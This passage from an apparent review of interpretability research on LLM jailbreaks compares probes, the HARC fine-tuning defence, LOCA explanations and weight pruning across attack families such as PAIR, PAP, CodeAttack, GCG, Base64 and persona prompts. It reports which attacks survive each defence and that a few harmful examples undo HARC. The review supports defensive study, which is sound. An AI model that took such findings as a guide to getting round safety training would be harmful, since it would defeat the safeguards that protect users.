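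In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) trained a separate classifier for each layer of eight models to distinguish jailbreaks from harmless prompts, which tests for the presence of a jailbreak rather than its success. The classifiers worked well in every model, and they describe the patterns as consistent. However, their data consisted mostly of personas, role play and explicit instructions to ignore safety rules, with no optimised attacks such as GCG or PAIR. The results therefore show consistency across models but not across widely different attack families.

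Three of the eight models were base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions or refuse harmful requests, and the classifiers worked in those too. Since base models have no trained refusal for a jailbreak to overcome, their signature must come from the prompt's content or style. The same features could account for much of the signature in the safety-trained models.

### Textual and physical danger

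*When Words Are Safe but Actions Kill* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines a transfer test with a comparison of directions, using instructions for household robots. It distinguishes "textual jailbreaks", such as "ignite the curtain", where the danger is obvious from the words, from "physical jailbreaks", such as "microwave an egg", where recognizing the danger takes knowledge of the physical world. Neither kind tries to get around a refusal, as a jailbreak usually does, so the study compares two kinds of harmful request rather than two kinds of attack.

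The researchers trained one probe to separate textual dangers from safe instructions and another to do the same for physical dangers. In Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, the angle between the two probes' weights was 72° to 76°. This looks like a large difference, since unrelated directions would be about 90° apart.

They then checked how large the angle would be if the groups did not really differ. In the 3B model, they randomly split the unsafe instructions into two groups of the same sizes as before, trained a probe on each, and repeated this 200 times. The average angle was 60°, with a standard deviation of only 1.6°, so the difference between textual and physical danger added about 16°. Without this comparison, most of the angle could be mistaken for evidence of separate signals, so studies that compare probes for different jailbreak families need the same check.

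The textual probe detected only 20% to 33% of physical dangers, while the physical probe detected 68% to 85% of textual ones. The physical probe's success suggests that the two kinds of danger have something in common inside the model. How the researchers sorted the instructions may explain the imbalance. They counted an unsafe instruction as textual if it contained any of 25 keywords, such as "drop" or "break", and as physical otherwise. The textual probe could therefore rely on words that the physical examples lacked by definition.

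To rule out such shortcuts, the researchers built a second dataset in which the danger depends on the combination of an object and a place. For example, a metal fork is dangerous in a microwave but safe on a table, and many other objects are safe in a microwave. A classifier based on individual words did no better than chance. A probe on Qwen2.5 3B reached an AUC of 0.72 on combinations missing from its training data, compared with 0.40 when the researchers reassigned the labels without regard to physics. The activations contain some information about physical danger beyond the words themselves, but much less than the probe's AUC of 0.91 on familiar combinations suggests.

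## Interventions that stop some attack families and not others

Researchers get more direct evidence by changing the model and checking which attacks still work than by using probes, because a probe that misses an attack may only have learned the wrong feature. Chua and colleagues changed the model with HARC (Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling), a fine-tuning method based on their harmfulness–refusal plane. If DAN weakens only the refusal signal and PAIR weakens only the harmfulness signal, a model in which the two signals rise together should resist both attacks.

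### How HARC trains the two signals

HARC adds a small set of trainable weights, about 1% of the model's size, and adjusts them to reduce several penalties. For each harmful training prompt, let $p_{\text{harm}}$ be the cosine similarity with the harmfulness direction at the last token of the request, and $p_{\text{ref}}$ the similarity with the refusal direction at the template. The main penalty is:

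$$\mathcal{L} = \max(0,\ 0.5 - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\ 0.5 - p_{\text{ref}})$$

If a prompt has a harmfulness similarity of 0.6 and a refusal similarity of 0.1, the first term is 0 and the second is 0.4, so training increases the refusal signal. On harmless prompts, any positive similarity with either direction adds to the penalty. The same kind of penalty applies to the average activation over the first 32 tokens of the answer, so that the model can still refuse if an attack hides the harm in the prompt. Another term trains the model to write refusals, and a heavily weighted term keeps its answers to harmless prompts close to the original model's.

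The word "coupling" is slightly misleading, because the formula doesn't make either signal depend on the other. Each term drops to zero once its own similarity reaches 0.5. HARC raises both signals on the same prompts, and any link between them has to develop from that. The two directions did become more alike in the trained layers (25 to 28 in Llama-3.1 8B) and in later layers. On the plane, DAN and PAIR prompts moved to where plain harmful requests lie, but CodeAttack prompts stayed among the harmless ones.

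### Results by attack

Chua and colleagues tested each attack on 100 harmful requests. The attack columns below give judge ratings, rescaled to run from 0 (refusal) to 100 (full compliance), not the percentage of attempts that succeeded. The last column gives the percentage of harmless but alarming-sounding requests that the model refused. "Refusal training" is ordinary fine-tuning on HARC's data, and "anchored refusal training" adds the term that protects harmless answers. DPO (direct preference optimisation) trains a model to prefer safe answers to unsafe ones.

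| Model and training | PAIR | PAP | CodeAttack | Harmless refused |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1 8B, original | 47.0 | 65.5 | 35.0 | 10.9% |
| Refusal training | 4.7 | 3.7 | 45.5 | 23.9% |
| Anchored refusal training | 18.0 | 13.0 | 39.0 | 6.5% |
| HARC | 6.0 | 1.0 | 29.0 | 3.5% |
| DPO | 3.5 | 4.0 | 15.7 | 48.8% |
| HARC, then DPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | 6.0 | 10.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, original | 74.8 | 72.8 | 41.7 | 9.1% |
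| Refusal training | 15.7 | 27.5 | 50.5 | 33.9% |
| Anchored refusal training | 35.0 | 36.0 | 49.0 | 9.6% |
| HARC | 14.0 | 4.0 | 34.0 | 2.6% |
| DPO | 34.5 | 39.7 | 39.7 | 16.5% |
| HARC, then DPO | 35.0 | 27.0 | 19.0 | 5.7% |

HARC stopped nearly all PAP attacks, which use persuasive rewrites, and greatly weakened PAIR, but it had little effect on CodeAttack in either model. It didn't make the models more cautious about harmless requests, so a general increase in caution can't explain its success against PAIR and PAP.

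However, comparing HARC with the original model overstates how selective its coupling penalties are. Anchored refusal training is the better baseline because it includes everything in HARC except those penalties. Compared with that baseline, coupling lowered the Llama scores by 12 points for PAIR, 12 for PAP and 10 for CodeAttack, and the Qwen scores by 21, 32 and 15. The proportional reductions were still larger for the rewrites, PAIR and PAP, but much of the difference between families comes from ordinary refusal training, which helped against those two attacks but not against CodeAttack.

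The contrast also depends on the model's size. In Llama-3.1 70B, HARC reduced PAIR from 78.5 to 0.8 and PAP from 78.8 to 0.5, but it also reduced CodeAttack from 68.8 to 24.2. In Qwen2.5 72B, it reduced PAIR from 60.5 to 4.7 and PAP from 64.7 to 9.5, but CodeAttack only from 63.2 to 43.8. Chua and colleagues compared these larger models only with their original versions, so it is unknown how much of the reduction was due to coupling. CodeAttack was the hardest attack to stop in all four models.

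### Half a double dissociation, or a full one

In every model except Qwen2.5 72B, CodeAttack was weaker than PAIR before HARC and stronger afterwards. This suggests that CodeAttack is not simply the stronger attack, but both attacks could still be acting on a single signal. Suppose PAIR lowers the refusal signal to just below the model's threshold on 47 of 100 requests, while CodeAttack lowers it far below the threshold on 35 and leaves it unchanged on the rest. A small boost to the signal would then stop all 47 PAIR successes but none of the 35 CodeAttack successes.

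A double dissociation requires a second intervention that works better than HARC against CodeAttack and worse against the rewrites. DPO alone doesn't meet this condition on Llama, because it did better than HARC against both CodeAttack and PAIR. It did worse against PAP, but by only 3 points.

On Qwen, adding DPO after HARC cut the CodeAttack score from 34 to 19 but raised PAIR from 14 to 35 and PAP from 4 to 27. DPO could not have produced both changes by raising or lowering a single signal. With 100 requests per attack, the standard error of a difference between two scores is at most about 7 points, so chance in the choice of requests is unlikely to explain the PAIR and PAP results and fairly unlikely to explain the CodeAttack one.

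DPO may have undone part of HARC. Qwen's PAIR score was 35.0 after both kinds of training, close to the 34.5 it reached with DPO alone. HARC is also easy to undo deliberately. When Chua and colleagues fine-tuned the protected Llama on about 160 harmful examples, its resistance fell back to the original level. If DPO erased HARC's effect on PAIR while strengthening some other defence against the code attack, the two attacks still depend on partly different things inside the model. But this crossover comes from one training run, and it did not occur on Llama, where DPO after HARC improved resistance to all three attacks.

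Refusal training lowered the PAIR and PAP scores but raised CodeAttack's by 10.5 points on Llama and 8.8 on Qwen. If the rise is real, this result alone would rule out a single shared signal, because that signal would have to go up for one attack and down for the other. But each rise is only slightly larger than its possible standard error, and the score could also have risen because the model gave fuller answers to the same prompts.

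The most direct test in the study compares coupling in the prompt with coupling in the answer. PAIR and CodeAttack both leave a weak harmfulness signal in Llama's prompt, but only CodeAttack also leaves a weak refusal signal there. Chua and colleagues therefore expected coupling in the answer to matter most for CodeAttack. On Llama, the scores crossed as expected:

| Model and coupling | PAIR | CodeAttack |
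|---|---:|---:|
| Llama, prompt only | 8 | 27 |
| Llama, answer only | 11 | 22 |
| Qwen, prompt only | 8 | 27 |
| Qwen, answer only | 21 | 33 |

On Llama, the differences are 3 and 5 points, well within chance, and coupling in both places left CodeAttack at 29, worse than either kind alone. On Qwen, coupling in the prompt worked better against both attacks. HARC therefore provides half of a double dissociation on Llama and a full but unreplicated one on Qwen.

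### Why CodeAttack resists

Chua and colleagues' explanation is that HARC can only amplify a signal that already exists. They argue that the push from each penalty is proportional to how far an activation already extends along the direction, and CodeAttack's activations are nearly perpendicular to both. The formula implies the opposite. For an activation $h$ and a direction $v$ of length 1, the gradient of their cosine similarity and its length are:

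$$\nabla_h \cos(h, v) = \frac{v - \cos(h,v)\,\hat{h}}{\lVert h \rVert}, \qquad \lVert \nabla_h \cos(h,v) \rVert = \frac{\sqrt{1-\cos^2(h,v)}}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

The length is greatest when the cosine is 0, so a harmful prompt with activations perpendicular to both directions would receive the strongest push if it appeared in training. But the training data did not include the test prompts from CodeAttack, PAIR or PAP. A better version of the explanation is that HARC taught the model to respond to features that ordinary harmful requests share with PAIR and PAP prompts, and CodeAttack prompts mostly lack those features.

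This explanation does not fully account for the DPO results. On Llama, HARC followed by DPO cut CodeAttack to 6. The DPO data shared topics with the tests but no exact prompts, so the model probably did not learn to recognise the attack itself. It still solved 59.8% of the problems in a standard programming test, compared with 62.2% originally, so it had not started refusing all code. The model must therefore have some information that separates most CodeAttack prompts, or the answers to them, from ordinary programming tasks. It may detect the harm along a direction nobody measured, or only once it begins to write.

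General caution may account for part of the improvement. After both kinds of training, Llama refused 19.5% of harmless requests on a second test, up from 7.4%. But caution alone doesn't reliably stop CodeAttack. RepBend, another training method that reshapes activations, made Llama refuse 88% of harmless requests that sounded alarming and cut PAIR's score to 1.3, yet CodeAttack still scored 29.5. On Qwen, RepBend cut CodeAttack's score to 2.5, but the model refused every harmless request in the same test. Testing harmless requests in CodeAttack's template would show whether DPO taught the model to recognise the harm or only to refuse anything in that format. It is also unclear whether models recognise harm in encoded requests, which is a reason to test jailbreak steering vectors on them. Ball and colleagues left such requests out.

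### Explaining one jailbreak at a time

Fine-tuning changes a model's response to every prompt, so it can hide differences between individual attacks. LOCA, the method that Kumar and Ahuja use to find the fewest changes that restore refusal, explains each jailbreak separately. It works on one layer at a time, using the concept directions of a sparse autoencoder:

1. The model processes the plain request, which it refuses, and the jailbreak, which it answers. LOCA records the probabilities of the first word of each reply and matches the tokens of the two prompts.
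2. For every jailbreak token and every concept direction, LOCA estimates how much closer the two sets of probabilities would become if the jailbreak's value along that direction were the same as in the plain request.
3. It makes the single change with the largest estimated benefit, leaving the rest of the activation alone.
4. It runs the later layers again, recalculates all the estimates and repeats, up to 20 times.

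The estimate for token $i$ and direction $v$ multiplies a slope by a distance:

$$d(i,v) = \big(\nabla_{h_i}\text{KL}\cdot v\big)\,\big((h_i^{\text{plain}} - h_i^{\text{jailbreak}})\cdot v\big)$$

KL measures the gap between the two sets of probabilities. Suppose a code concept has a strength of 3 in the jailbreak and 1 in the plain request, and each extra unit widens the gap by 2. Lowering the concept's strength to 1 should reduce the gap by about 4. If a harm concept is too weak by 0.5 and each missing unit widens the gap by 5, correcting it should reduce the gap by only 2.5, so LOCA changes the code concept first. LOCA then recalculates, because that change may make the harm concept matter more or less.

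In Llama-3.1 8B, LOCA restored refusal after an average of six to eight changes in the early layers. Gemma-3 27B needed about nine from layer 36 onwards, Qwen3 8B about 10 by layer 22, and Gemma-2 2B about 12 by layer 10. Two earlier methods, which average over tokens and choose all their changes at once, often failed even after 20 changes. A few well-chosen changes can undo many jailbreaks, but this alone does not show that the same changes work for every family.

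The location of the changes shifted with depth. At layer 3 of Llama, LOCA mostly selected tokens in the user's request. At layer 7 it did not strongly favour any type of token, and by layer 15 it favoured the template tokens, along with punctuation in the request. Any successful method should find this shift, because changes to the request stop mattering once its information has reached the template.

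In Kumar and Ahuja's "Developer Mode" example, an AutoDAN prompt about acquiring firearms illegally, the two changes at layer 11 were made at different tokens. One strengthened the harmful-request concept at a template token, which may restore the refusal signal regardless of what had lowered it. The other weakened the code concept at a punctuation mark in the user's prompt. This second change is more specific to this jailbreak, because it suggests that the persona made the request look partly like a programming task. Kumar and Ahuja's explanation for layer 3 is harder to trust. They interpret the first change there as evidence that the model treated inventing information as harmless, but the concept they weakened responds to generic text with no clear pattern.

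To use LOCA as evidence about jailbreak families, researchers would need to count which concepts and tokens it selects for each family. Kumar and Ahuja report only averages over all jailbreaks, and their test set is uneven because it contains only the attacks that worked on each model. If explanations for persona jailbreaks mostly strengthened refusal at the template tokens, while explanations for code jailbreaks mostly strengthened harm at the request tokens, this would support the idea that the two families succeed for different reasons. Applying one family's changes to prompts from another would test this further.

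LOCA worked just as well when Kumar and Ahuja matched the request tokens at random, which complicates such a count. They suggest that most tokens in a plain harmful request carry similar safety information, so almost any of them can supply what the jailbreak lacks. If the match doesn't matter, the changes LOCA chooses may reveal more about what triggers a refusal than about what the jailbreak altered.

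LOCA also measures refusal by the first word of the reply. In 10% of eligible examples for Llama and 5.5% for Gemma-2, the jailbroken answer began with the same word as the refusal, leaving LOCA little to correct. A few jailbreak types account for most of these cases, including personas that make the model refuse before it answers. A count by family would misrepresent those types unless it used a measure that covers more of the reply.

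### A common last stage

Attacks that defeat refusal in different ways still have to produce a harmful answer, and they may all rely on the same part of the model to write it. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for that part in the model's weights, the fixed numbers that it learns in training. They made each model produce harmful answers, then estimated how much each weight $W_{ij}$ helped:

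$$I(W_{ij}) = W_{ij}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W_{ij}}$$

$\mathcal{L}$ is high when the harmful answer is unlikely, so a strongly negative score means that setting the weight to zero should make that answer less likely. Orgad and colleagues removed the weights with the most negative scores, except those that also mattered for ordinary instructions. They removed 0.0005% to 0.001% of each model's weights, or roughly 40,000 to 80,000 out of 8 billion.

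The table shows average harmfulness before and after each intervention, on a scale from 0 to 1 that reflects both willingness and useful detail. Empty cells mark attacks that did not work on the original model.

| Attack | Llama-3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 14B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Base64 | – | 0.139 → 0.016 | 0.112 → 0.027 |
| GCG | 0.281 → 0.002 | – | – |
| Translation with the AIM persona | 0.238 → 0.001 | 0.150 → 0.001 | 0.337 → 0.002 |
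| Many-shot, 256 dialogues | 0.425 → 0.239 | 0.286 → 0.021 | 0.240 → 0.013 |

One set of weights thus matters for encodings, suffixes and personas. It also matters across topics, because intervening on weights chosen using only malware requests reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm.

The pruned models also refused more often, which could explain much of the drop in the table. To test this, Orgad and colleagues also removed the models' ability to refuse and prefilled the start of a harmful answer. Harmfulness still fell sharply, and the models often produced repetitive or meaningless text. The researchers also found that removing the weights for either refusing or writing harmful answers left the other ability largely intact. A jailbreak could therefore disable refusal without changing the part of the model that writes harmful answers.

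Many-shot prompts on Llama are the exception. The pruned model's harmfulness was 0.004 with four dialogues but reached 0.245 with 16, slightly above the original model's 0.218. The dialogues in the prompt might reteach the model to write harmful answers, much as fine-tuning on harmful examples largely restored that ability. Both pruned Qwen models resisted even 256 dialogues, so many-shot attacks don't always overcome pruning.

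Pruning, like any intervention that acts late, doesn't show whether the attacks work through one mechanism or several before the answer begins. Orgad and colleagues claim only that the pruned weights are necessary for harmful answers, not that they form the whole mechanism.

### Attacks that transfer between models

Differences between families also appear when researchers try the same jailbreak on several models. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) covers 33 attacks on 20 open models. Jailbreaks transferred more often between models that represented harmless prompts similarly, and when they worked strongly on the first model. Training one model on another's answers to harmless prompts made the two more similar, and jailbreaks then transferred between them more often.

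Persona attacks transferred between models far more often than cipher attacks did. The researchers suggest that attacks in natural language exploit representations that many models share, while ciphers exploit quirks of individual models. If so, the two families depend on different properties of a model, though this comparison is qualitative and doesn't measure what happens inside the model.

Differences in ability could produce the same pattern. A cipher can't work on a model that can't decode it, even if the cipher would otherwise disable refusal in the usual way. In Orgad and colleagues' tests, none of the three models could decode ROT13, and Llama-3.1 8B could not decode Base64 either. Almost any chat model can follow a persona prompt. Ciphers may also transfer less because they work less reliably on the first model, which by itself predicts poor transfer. A fairer comparison would use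 only models that can answer harmless questions in the cipher and match the persona and cipher attacks by their success on the first model.
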